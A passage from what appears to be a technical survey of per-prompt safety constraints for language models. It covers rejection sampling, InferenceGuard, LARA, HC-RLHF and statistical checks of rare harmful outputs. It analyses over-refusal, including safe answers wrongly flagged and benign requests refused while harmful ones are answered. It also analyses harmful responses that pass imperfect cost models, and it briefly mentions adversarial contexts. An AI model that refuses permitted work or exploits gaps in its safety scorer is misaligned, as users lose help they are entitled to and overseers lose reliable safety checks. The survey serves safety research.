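On HarmBench, five weightings beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it, and power weights had the largest lead, about 10 points. Equal and Wang weights lost slightly more often than they won. For several weightings, the win or loss rate varied between seeds by more than the lead over Safe RLHF, so three seeds are too few to rank them.

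The two methods also differ in more than their constraints. RAD used a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic, whereas Safe RLHF used PPO. The cost model that guided training also rated the responses in the first column. It is unclear whether a score of zero from this model marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. The paper describes fitting the model with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, which does not set a zero point, but also says that it follows Safe RLHF's procedure, which does.

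### What happens when two prompts change places

Neither RAD nor the chance constraint guarantees safety on any particular prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, one asking for a safe dose of a painkiller and the other for an insulting poem.

| Policy | Cost, painkiller | Cost, poem | Pooled costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-10$ | 5 | Half $-10$, half 5 |
| B | 5 | $-10$ | Half $-10$, half 5 |

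The pooled distributions are identical, and so is every measure computed from them, including the mean, the share of unsafe responses, CVaR and all spectral risk measures. If A is the reference model and B is the trained policy, RAD's comparison shows no change at any quantile, even though the answer about the painkiller has become unsafe.

The method of Entesari and Fazlyab is somewhat more sensitive, because it compares each stored response with its own earlier likelihood. If the safe answer about the painkiller became much less likely, that example would count as a violation. But the constraint limits only the number of violations, so with 5,000 stored examples and a tolerance of 5%, any 250 can exceed the limit. Protecting every stored example would require a tolerance below 0.02%, which is very hard to check with batches of ten.

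A developer could instead limit CVaR separately for each prompt:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(C(Y,x)\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

This would prevent one prompt from offsetting another and would imply a per-prompt chance constraint with $\delta = \alpha$. It would also need many more responses per prompt than the two that RAD samples, because with $\alpha = 10\%$, ten responses contain on average one from the tail.

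## Can a limit be enforced while the response is being generated?

A developer can enforce a limit during generation, where a per-prompt limit is easier to enforce than in training. The system can draw several responses to a prompt, score them and choose which one to show the user. Its choice for one prompt doesn't affect any other, whereas training changes parameters that all prompts share. It can also apply the limit to prompts that never appeared in training. But the limit applies to a score, and a harmful response can have an acceptable score.

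### Choosing among sampled responses

The simplest scheme works as follows.

1. The model writes $N$ responses to the prompt.
2. The cost model scores them, and the system discards every response with a cost above zero.
3. The system returns the remaining response with the highest reward, or a fixed refusal if none remains.

This enforces the every-response constraint exactly on every prompt, as judged by the cost model. Fine-tuning cannot do this because it never lowers the probability of a response to exactly zero, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024).

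If a share $u$ of the model's responses to a prompt are unsafe, all $N$ draws fail with probability $u^N$.

| Unsafe share of responses | All 32 draws fail | Mean draws until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically never | 2 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 10 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 96.8% | 1,000 |

When every draw fails, the user gets the fixed refusal. This does little harm if the request deserved a refusal anyway, but the user misses out if a safe and useful answer existed and the model rarely found it. The method also takes more computation, since the system writes and scores 32 responses instead of one, and makes the user wait, since the system can't show any text until it has chosen a response.

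Returning the first response that passes requires less computation. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that this takes $1/G$ draws on average if a share $G$ of responses pass. A harmless prompt therefore usually needs only one draw.

Kim and colleagues show that, of all the distributions that always satisfy the constraint, this version produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If the original model already maximizes reward minus a penalty for drift, the result is the best policy for that objective when every response must satisfy the constraint. Training with a finite multiplier could not reach this policy.

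Training can still reduce the number of draws. Kim and colleagues first train the model to imitate the target distribution $g$, and then discard whatever still fails. If $a'$ is the trained model, $g'$ is its output after the failures are gone, and $A$ is the share of its responses that pass, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,a') = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,g') - \ln A.$$

Neither $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,g')$ nor $-\ln A$ can be negative. If training brings the model within a divergence of 0.5 of the target, at least $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%, of its responses pass, and the final output is also within 0.5 of the target. The experiments tested constraints that text include certain words or that stories end happily, but did not test safety constraints.

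The selection rule in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* penalizes a candidate's excess cost instead of discarding the candidate. With ten candidates, over 90% of the chosen responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF. The rule does not guarantee a safe response, because the penalty is finite and all ten candidates may be unsafe.

### Unsafe responses that pass

Drawing more responses does not make the cost model more accurate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem by having models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then running a more thorough set on it. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first set and failed the second, and no number of attempts could remove these errors. When a faulty program carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

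The same problem is worse for safety if the system picks the most helpful response that passes. Suppose that 90% of responses to a prompt are harmful, and that the cost model passes 5% of the harmful ones and 95% of the safe ones. A system that returns the first response to pass gives a harmful answer about 32% of the time. Suppose instead that it draws 32 responses and returns the passing one with the highest reward, and that a detailed harmful answer always gets a higher reward than a refusal. At least one harmful answer then passes 77% of the time, and the system returns one whenever that happens. With 100 draws, this rises to 99%.

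Two experiments suggest that such errors are common. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* used a harmlessness scorer with values from $-36$ to 0 to rate responses from Zephyr-7B, an open model. GPT-4 judged just over 90% of the responses scoring $-12$ or higher to be harmless, so nearly a tenth were not. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different scorer. Above the threshold, the share of safe responses levelled off at about 90%. The simple scheme therefore guarantees a limit on scores but not on real harm.

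### InferenceGuard's running budget

A system that checks only finished responses wastes work on those that go wrong early. InferenceGuard, which Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, introduce, tracks the cost while the model writes. Each token has a cost $c_t \ge 0$, and the whole response has a budget $d$. The *safety state* $z_t$ records how much of the budget remains:

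$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs slightly less weight. In the experiments $\gamma$ was 0.999, so it can be ignored here. With a budget of 10, three passages costing 3, 4 and 5 leave 7, then 3, then $-2$. Since costs are never negative, a response that has overspent cannot recover.

The method then replaces the constraint with a penalty. A response is scored by its reward while some budget remains, but its penalty becomes infinite once the budget runs out. Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy under this rule has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. This follows because any nonzero probability of an over-budget response would make the expected penalty infinite.

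The theorem assumes that costs are never negative, that some policy can stay within the budget, and that the system finds the best policy. It also assumes an infinite penalty, while the working system uses a large finite one. Ji and colleagues prove that as the finite penalty grows, the best achievable values converge to those under an infinite penalty.

To choose well partway through a response, the system has to predict how the response will end. Ji and colleagues train a second network, the critic, with about 0.7 billion parameters. Its inputs are $z_t$ and the main model's internal activations (its *latent space*). One output predicts whether any budget will remain at the end, and the other predicts the final reward. They train the critic on five responses to each training prompt. A further theorem shows that the best policy in the latent space is also the best policy for the text itself,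 if the activations contain all the information needed to determine the costs and the next state.

The critic works in the latent space, but the search runs over pieces of text:

1. The model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. The system gives the large penalty to any continuation that has overspent or that the critic expects to overspend. It ranks the others by expected reward.
3. If every continuation fails, the model tries once more, without the tokens it has already used at the same positions.
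4. The system keeps the best quarter of the continuations and extends them in the same way, up to a total of 128 tokens.
5. It returns the response with the best final score.

The algorithm never refuses, so if the second attempt in the third step also fails, it continues with whatever it has, and an over-budget response can reach the user. The theorem describes an ideal policy that this search only approximates.

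### InferenceGuard's results

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with a budget of 10. They used Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, a safety-trained model from the Safe RLHF project. Some comparison methods ranked responses by reward minus a fixed multiple (5) of the cost, while others used InferenceGuard's budget rule.

| Model | Method | Within budget | Mean reward | Mean cost | Seconds per response |
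|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | One response | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| | Best of 200, multiplier | 54.2% | 5.25 | $-0.72$ | 58 |
| | Best of 200, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 0.67 | 58 |
| | Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 0.64 | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | $-0.63$ | 65 |
| | InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | $-1.01$ | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | One response | 75.9% | 5.83 | $-2.89$ | 1.2 |
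| | Best of 200, multiplier | 85.8% | 6.61 | $-3.62$ | 58 |
| | Best of 200, budget | 97.8% | 9.01 | $-2.98$ | 58 |
| | Beam search, budget | 97.4% | 10.31 | $-2.94$ | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard, no critic | 99.7% | 10.26 | $-2.96$ | 39 |
| | InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | $-2.94$ | 39 |

*Beam search* is the same block-by-block search without the second attempt or the critic. On Alpaca-7B, the second attempt accounts for most of the improvement, from 59% to 88%, and the critic adds 3 points. On the safety-trained model, simpler methods already came close to 100%.

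The table also shows safety compensation during generation. On both models, choosing the best of 200 responses with a multiplier gave a lower mean cost than using the budget, but fewer responses stayed within the limit. A multiplier keeps favoring lower costs among responses that are already acceptable, which reduces both reward and mean cost without bringing the failing responses within the limit.

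The rows for the best of 200 with a budget come closest to the simplest scheme, except that the system returns an over-budget response when nothing passes. Even with 500 draws, only 65.7% of Alpaca-7B's responses were within the budget, so apparently none of the 500 passed for about a third of the prompts. If each draw for a prompt had even a 1% chance of passing, all 500 would fail less than 1% of the time. So on many of these prompts, Alpaca-7B almost never gives a passing response. Returning a fixed refusal when nothing passes would take far less compute than searching further, and it would have brought the share within the budget to 100%.

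The theorem assumes that the cost model never gives scores below zero, but in the experiments it evidently does, since many of the mean costs are negative. Negative costs increase the remaining budget, which allows safety compensation within a single response. For example, an opening full of warnings that scored $-20$ would raise the remaining budget from 10 to 30, so a later passage with a cost of 25 would stay within the limit. Setting negative token costs to zero would prevent this.

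InferenceGuard's guarantee concerns the cost model's score. The 100% result also reflects that score, because the same cost model guided the search and scored the responses. A response can stay within the budget and still be poor. When guided by cost alone, ARGS, a method that picks one token at a time, kept 98.4% of Beaver-7B-v3's responses within the budget, but their mean reward was 0.01 and the published examples are barely grammatical. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreak attempts to future work.

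### A risk budget for each prompt

Some systems can tolerate failures on a prompt if they are rare enough. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) gives each prompt $x$ a *risk budget* $\varepsilon(x)$, the highest acceptable probability that a response to it is invalid. The paper applies this per-prompt chance constraint to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, rather than to harmful content.

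Before answering, the system tests whether the model can meet the budget on that prompt:

1. The model answers the prompt, and an automatic verifier marks the response valid or invalid.
2. The system updates $\hat R_n$, the share of invalid responses among the $n$ drawn so far, and a margin of error $r_n$.
3. If $\hat R_n + r_n \le \varepsilon(x)$, the prompt passes. The model writes one more response, and the user receives it.
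4. If $\hat R_n - r_n > \varepsilon(x)$, the prompt fails and the system gives no answer.
5. If the test is still undecided after 40 draws, the system also gives no answer.

The margin of error is

$$r_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2\log_2(2n)/\alpha\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict, set at 5%. An ordinary margin of error assumes that the number of draws was fixed in advance. Checking after every draw and stopping at a convenient moment would make errors more likely, so the formula includes an allowance for repeated checks. The test is quick when the true failure rate is far from the budget. Halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of draws.

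The test identifies prompts on which the model is reliable enough, but doesn't improve the model's answers. If the model isn't reliable enough on a prompt, the prompt gets no answer, even if the model produced several valid ones during the test. The test also requires independent draws, so a system that always picks the most probable token could not use it.

The user receives a new response that the verifier has not checked. The experiments used a budget of 40%, so a certified prompt could still produce a false answer that often. Returning one of the responses that the verifier had already marked valid would be safer and would not need the test. The test makes more sense when many users send the same prompt, because the system could certify it once and then answer without further checks.

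Mohandas tested the method with Llama-3.3-70B on short factual questions. The hard group included questions with no knowable answer, such as ones about future events.

| Questions | Certified | Rejected | Mean draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

The verifier found none of the returned answers invalid. Two simpler methods, which accept answers when the model is confident or when its samples agree, answered nearly every question and often got the hard ones wrong. The paper attributes the zero error rate to the method's construction, but a 40% budget permits many errors. The rate was more likely zero because the model almost always answered the certified questions correctly.

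The reported numbers of draws also do not fit the formula. At a budget of 40%, certification takes at least 17 draws, even if every response is valid, but the easy questions took 9.3 on average. Rejection takes at least 7 draws, even if every response is invalid, but the hard questions took 6.1 on average. The experiments must have used a different margin or different settings, so it is unclear which guarantee they tested.

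The same test could limit harmful responses, with a cost model as the verifier. But safety would need a much smaller budget, and at 1% the formula requires about 32,000 valid responses in a row. In both uses, the guarantee covers the verifier's verdicts, so a false or harmful response that the verifier misses does not count as a failure.

### One multiplier applied during generation

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, a method that also leaves the model unchanged but uses the same multiplier for every prompt. The reference model first writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts. A search then finds the multiplier $\lambda$ at which the best policy's mean cost over these prompts equals the threshold. To allow for differences between the calibration prompts and real use, the researchers repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples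 of the data and take a value near the top of the results. This takes about two minutes. For each new prompt, the system draws 20 responses and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

LARA therefore solves the average-constrained problem, in which safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others. Choosing the single best response can strengthen this effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a benign and a harmful prompt, the sample for each prompt contains both a full answer and a refusal.

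| Multiplier | Benign prompt | Harmful prompt | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Full answer | Full answer | 1 |
| 0.67 to 0.75 | Refusal | Full answer | $-0.5$ |
| Above 0.75 | Refusal | Refusal | $-2.5$ |

The smallest multiplier that satisfies the average constraint makes the system refuse the benign request and answer the harmful one. The simplest scheme would do the opposite with the same samples and scores, because it discards the harmful answer and then picks the more helpful of the benign ones.

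The paper presents the calibrated multiplier as the exact solution for choosing among complete responses, though the best policy samples responses with probabilities that depend on their scores, while LARA always picks the top one. The difference was small in practice. For Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers varied the threshold and measured the mean cost of the chosen responses.

| Threshold | Multiplier | Mean cost |
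|---|---|---|
| $-3.00$ | 0 | $-3.50$ |
| $-3.50$ | 0.07 | $-3.64$ |
| $-4.00$ | 0.61 | $-4.13$ |
| $-4.25$ | 1.66 | $-4.38$ |
| $-4.50$ | 17.37 | $-4.52$ |
| $-5.00$ | None | Cannot be met |

LARA met every achievable threshold. The multiplier rises steeply near $-4.5$ because the system can only choose among responses the model has already generated.

These thresholds do not separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The researchers trained the cost model only on comparisons, so its zero has no fixed meaning, and they chose the thresholds to suit each model's starting costs, $-4$ for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B. LARA's constraint therefore applies to the average of a relative score, which limits real harm less directly than a constraint based on safety labels would.

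The researchers then compared methods on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, scoring responses with separate reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. For Llama-3.2-3B, LARA best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF did better than both LARA and SafeDPO. Responses were much more harmful without the multiplier, but raising the multiplier from 0.6 to 2.0 made them less helpful and only slightly safer.

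With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the multiplier made almost no difference. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini tends to conflate helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. That may be right, but one would also expect this result if the multiplier changed the learned scorers' ratings more than the actual harm. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations.

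LARA can also guide the choice of each token, but its calibration is then only a heuristic. ARGS and a related method, PARGS, produced less helpful text than the original model. ARGS scores unfinished text with a model trained on complete responses, and PARGS assumes that the opening of a better response is itself better. A third method, CD-Q, worked best of the three. It trains a network, much like InferenceGuard's critic, to predict the final score from the text so far.

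### Recalculating the multiplier at every token

SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, calculates a new multiplier for each prompt and each token. It samples completions from each of the ten most likely next tokens to estimate how helpful and how harmless the finished response would be. The multiplier then raises the probability of safer tokens only as far as the harmlessness threshold requires, so surplus safety on another prompt has no effect.

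The threshold still applies to an average over possible continuations, so an individual response can fall below it. The system also uses a quick approximation of the multiplier because solving for it exactly would take too long. The paper's theorems bound how much this approximation reduces the combined objective, but not how far the response may miss the threshold.

On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% higher than that of a method that gives helpfulness and harmlessness fixed weights. The fixed-weight method was more harmless, as one would expect, because SITAlign stops optimizing for harmlessness once it reaches the threshold. The researchers set that threshold so that SITAlign would win or tie half of its harmlessness comparisons with the baseline model. That rate is an average over prompts, so it does not show how many individual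 prompts met their limit.

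## How can a prompt-by-prompt limit be checked?

A developer can check the limit on one prompt by sampling many responses and scoring them with a cost model. The number of responses needed grows quickly as the tolerated failure rate falls, and more sampling does not correct the cost model's mistakes. Checking the average cost across prompts takes much less sampling. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) is a training method with a statistical safety guarantee that covers only this average.

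### A guarantee about the average

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applies an older idea. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that a learning algorithm should rarely return a bad solution, whatever data it receives:

$$\Pr\big(g(a(S)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

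Here $S$ is the data, $a(S)$ is the solution the algorithm returns, $g$ is a user-chosen measure of undesirable behavior, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. In 200 trials of simulated insulin treatment, an algorithm of this kind never made dangerously low blood sugar more common, while a standard algorithm often did.

In HC-RLHF, $g$ is the trained model's mean cost minus a threshold $\tau$. The method works as follows.

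1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Training maximizes reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which the mean cost plus $K$ times the standard deviation of the costs must not exceed $\tau$.
3. The trained model answers the $m$ held-out prompts. The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost, $\bar C + t\,s/\sqrt{m}$, where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.
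4. If the bound is within the threshold, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The pessimism in the second step makes the model more likely to pass the test. Training compares many versions of the model on the same data, so the version it picks tends to look safer than it is. The value of $K$ depends on the batch size $B$ and the number of held-out prompts:

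$$K = 4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + 2\,\frac{t_m}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

With $\delta = 10\%$, batches of 64 and 4,000 held-out prompts, $K$ would be about 0.69.

This extra term partly counteracts safety compensation because it penalizes spread. In the earlier example of two equally common prompts with costs of $-10$ and 5, the mean is $-2.5$ and the standard deviation is 7.5. The pessimistic estimate is $-2.5 + 0.69 \times 7.5 \approx 2.7$, so training would reject this policy at a threshold of zero. But $K$ shrinks as batches grow, and the final test has a much smaller margin. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the upper bound for the same policy is about $-2.35$, so it passes easily even though half its responses are unsafe.

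According to the theorem, the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds the threshold $\tau$. This doesn't mean that 90% of prompts or responses are safe when $\delta = 10\%$. "No Solution Found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a model would also satisfy the guarantee. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. As printed, the algorithm compares the bound on the cost with zero instead of $\tau$. For a negative threshold, the test should subtract $\tau$ from each cost before making that comparison.

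The researchers ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and 1,000 training prompts, allowing a failure rate of at most $\delta = 10\%$. No trial returned a model above the threshold. This barely supports the promised rate, because 30 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five thresholds from 0 to $-12$. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, $-9$ and $-12$. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF less harmful in 46% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 29%.

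The cost model in these experiments learned from rankings alone, so the guarantee, like LARA's constraint, concerns the average of a relative score.

Thomas and colleagues allow any number of constraints, each with its own measure and $\delta$. A developer could write a constraint for every prompt, but would then need enough data to test each constraint.

### How many responses does one prompt need?

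If a model fails on a prompt with probability $p$, then $n$ independent responses are all safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ safe responses, a developer can rule out every $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. With 95% confidence,

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 responses to a single prompt, all of them safe.

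Checking many prompts also requires more responses to each. With a 5% chance of error per test, about 500 out of 10,000 prompts that were exactly at the limit would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 10,000, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error per test by 10,000. By Boole's inequality, the overall chance of error is then at most 5%. The 3 in the formula becomes $-\ln(0.000005) \approx 12.2$.

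| Tolerated failure rate | Responses, one prompt alone | Responses per prompt, 10,000 prompts jointly | Total for 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,200 | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 12,200 | 122 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 122,000 | 1.22 billion |

By contrast, a pooled limit of 0.01% takes only 30,000 responses in total, one to each of 30,000 random prompts.

The figures in the table are minimums because a single unsafe response fails the test. A model that gives one unsafe response in 100,000 is ten times safer than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but it would still fail the test on a single prompt about a quarter of the time. In the joint test, it would fail on about 70% of the prompts. Allowing one unsafe response makes such a model less likely to fail, but raises the requirement for one prompt from 30,000 responses to about 47,000.

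A limit on each prompt's mean cost is much easier to check. If the responses to a prompt have a mean cost of $-1$ and a standard deviation of 3, about 25 responses give an even chance of confirming that the mean is below zero. Joint confidence over 10,000 prompts requires about 175 responses per prompt, or fewer than 2 million in total. But this constraint permits far more harm. In the example with a benign and a harmful prompt, it allowed full answers to the harmful prompt a quarter of the time.

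A developer can also settle for showing that most prompts meet the limit. If about 315 prompts drawn at random each pass the 30,000-response test, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of use involves prompts that break the limit. This takes about 9.5 million responses. The test doesn't identify which prompts break the limit.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Ordinary sampling spends nearly all its draws on safe responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. If $q$ is the unsafe version and $C_{01}$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, the estimate from $k$ responses is

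$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\; C_{01}(y_i, x), \qquad y_i \sim q(\cdot \mid x).$$

This technique is called importance sampling. For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives the same answer with probability 0.1, each harmful draw counts as 0.001 of a failure. Among 500 draws, about 50 will be harmful, which gives an estimate of $50 \times 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001$.

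The researchers make the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which pushes the model away from refusing. If the push is too strong, the unsafe version produces text the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the estimate unreliable. They therefore mix the two models or return to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings on a tenth of the queries.

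They first measured how often checking a single response misses harmful outputs that repeated sampling finds. On 313 plainly harmful queries, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% when it always chose the most probable token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses per query, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the queries. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

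At 500 responses per prompt, estimates for 10,000 prompts would take 5 million responses instead of 1.22 billion. But an estimate is weaker than the bound that 1.22 billion responses would give. If the unsafe version rarely produces one particular kind of harmful answer, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign of the error. The lowest estimates are also hard to verify. For one query to Phi-4, Angell and colleagues report a probability of 5 in a trillion, which cannot be confirmed by comparison with 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

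### Bounds from searching the tree of responses

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, given a fixed definition of harm. They treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree, where each branch adds a token and has a known probability. The search follows branches that are likely and whose activations are close to a harmful direction. Whenever it finds a harmful text, it adds that text's probability to a total. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this total, even if the search chooses its branches poorly.

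They also calculate ordinary confidence intervals from samples. With no failures among $n$ responses, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about $3.7/n$. The table compares the two bounds at a temperature of 1, with each method allowed to generate 1,000 tokens and the model choosing among its ten most likely tokens.

| Request | Model | Certain lower bound | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
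| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 0.00000000000002 | 26.4% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0000004 | 5.2% |
| Software for breaking into Wi-Fi | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0000000008 | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00000002 | 10.2% |

None of these results show whether a prompt meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, since every lower bound is below the limit and every upper bound is far above it. The token budget was tiny, enough for about 12 responses in the first row. More sampling would lower the upper bounds at the usual rate of $3.7/n$, which the tree search does not improve. In the first three rows, the test for harm was just a short list of words, so a response could count as harmful for naming a chemical or a program.

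A lower bound on harm can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out. Their method also searches the tree, but always extends the most probable unfinished text and keeps track of everything it has not yet explored. The failure probability then satisfies

$$P_{\text{unsafe}} \le p \le P_{\text{unsafe}} + P_{\text{unexplored}},$$

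where $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the total probability of the unsafe responses found so far. No confidence level is involved, and the bounds hold whenever the search stops.

To certify a limit of 1 in 10,000, the search would have to resolve at least 99.99% of the model's probability. This is feasible for very short or predictable answers. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of 80%, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Covering most of the distribution would take billions of different responses.

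The method is more useful for finding unsafe prompts. In tests of private data leaks, insecure code and toxic text, Wadhwa and colleagues certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did with the same budget. They also applied the method to random samples of adversarial contexts, which are instructions wrapped around a request to draw out bad behavior. For every model and task, at least 42% of these contexts were risky, with 95% confidence. The confidence level applies to this share, while the certificate for each sampled prompt holds with certainty.

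### Why cost-model errors matter more under strict limits

All these methods rely on a scorer to identify unsafe responses. Random scoring errors mostly cancel in an average, but not when every prompt has its own limit.

Suppose the cost model's score for each prompt equals the true cost plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The mean score over 10,000 prompts then has an error of only about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. But a prompt with a true cost of $-1$ gets a score above zero whenever the noise exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. The table gives the number of false alarms if all 10,000 prompts are equally safe.

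| True cost of every prompt | Prompts wrongly flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| $-1$ | about 1,590 |
| $-2$ | about 230 |
| $-3$ | about 14 |
| $-4.4$ | none, about 95% of the time |

To pass a strict check reliably, the model would therefore need a true cost of about $-4.4$ on every prompt, even though any cost below zero is safe. The noise also lets some unsafe prompts through, and one with a true cost of 1 passes 16% of the time.

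Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the noise only if each response has its own error. If a word in the prompt affects the cost model's scores, the model may misjudge every response in the same way, and more sampling won't remove that error. A systematic bias causes problems for both expected-cost and per-prompt limits. If every score is too high by 1, so is the overall mean, and prompts with a true cost of $-1$ fail half the time.

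Limits on rare failures are especially sensitive to false alarms. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how a judge's errors change the failure rate a developer should look for. If the judge flags a share $T$ of unsafe responses and a share $F$ of safe ones, a true failure rate of $\alpha$ appears as

$$\alpha' = F + (T - F)\,\alpha.$$

With $T = 90\%$ and $F = 1\%$, a model that never fails appears to fail 1% of the time, and a model at a limit of 0.01% appears to fail 1.0089% of the time. Even if the developer knew $T$ and $F$ exactly, they would need about 3.4 million judged responses to one prompt to give a model that never fails an even chance of passing, whereas 30,000 would be enough with a perfect judge.

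In practice, the developer must also estimate the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues do this with a small set of human labels and make the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. Their main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses. At a tolerance of 0.01%, 100 human-labelled safe responses would leave an uncertainty in $F$ of about 1 percentage point, more than 100 times the difference the test has to detect. Error rates can also vary by topic, so a correction based on all prompts may be wrong for a particular prompt.

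### False alarms and needless refusals

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* provides evidence that false alarms can be very common. Pandit and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 prompts with both the Safe RLHF model and their own CS-RLHF model, then scored the responses with both projects' cost models. Human experts then reviewed the responses that a cost model had classified as safe.

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
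|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 |

The Safe RLHF model gave at least 714 safe responses, but its own cost model passed at most 86 of them and so flagged at least 88%. For the CS-RLHF model's safe responses, the share flagged was at least 74%. One flagged response told a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Another was a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

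The size of the problem depends heavily on the test. When Peng and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF model on other prompts, its cost model rated 90.6% of the responses safe. Pandit and colleagues' prompts include many attempts to get around safeguards, and some contain alarming words in a harmless context. Such prompts are the hardest for a scorer that reacts to keywords. On XSTest, a public benchmark that mixes harmless but alarming-sounding prompts with harmful ones, the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32 out of 1 on the two models' responses, while the CS-RLHF cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96.

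Pandit and colleagues blame the rankings used in training. They consider two safe responses, one slightly more harmful than the other, and fix the safer one's cost at $-0.9$. If the data contain enough comparisons, the ranking term outweighs the other response's safety label and pushes that response's cost above zero. In their example, this happens with five responses, which give twice as many comparisons as labels.

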